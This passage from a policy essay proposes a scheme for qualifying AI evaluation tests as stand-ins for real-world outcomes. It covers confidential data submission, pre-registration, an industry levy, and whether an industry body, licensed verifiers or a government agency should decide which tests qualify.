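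The statistical analysis requires less disclosure than this. The bone density team reduced each trial to an effect on density and an effect on fractures. A developer could likewise submit the change in a test score, the change in the real outcome and the margin of error for each, without revealing how it trained the model. The qualifying body would keep each company's numbers confidential and publish the fitted line, the number of models used to fit it and the threshold.

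Companies might submit only flattering comparisons, so they should register each one before they know the result. Evaluators working inside the companies could check a random sample of the comparisons against the original records. The companies would also have to define outcomes the same way, which they have little reason to do unless a regulator requires it.

### Who pays and who decides

Because every developer could use the evidence, a levy on all developers above a certain size would work better than a fee for each application. Two laboratory trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost as much as Active Site's. Split equally, that is about $630,000 for each of the six companies that agreed to the White House's December deadlines.

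An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could decide which tests qualify. It would have the expertise, but its members would be judging tests that could restrict their own products. Licensed verification organizations, as in the FRONTIER bill, could also decide, but they would have a reason to please the developers who pay them.

A government body such as CAISI has the strongest claim to run the scheme, because it could keep test questions secret and, if Congress gave it the power, require companies to supply data. It would also be vulnerable to political pressure. The administration's delay in publishing its voluntary testing framework is a poor precedent for a public program.

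In the best arrangement, independent researchers would run the studies with money from the levy, and the government body would decide on qualification by a deadline set in law. It would publish the reasons for its decisions, including refusals, so that a developer could not take a rejected test to a more lenient verifier and present it as new.
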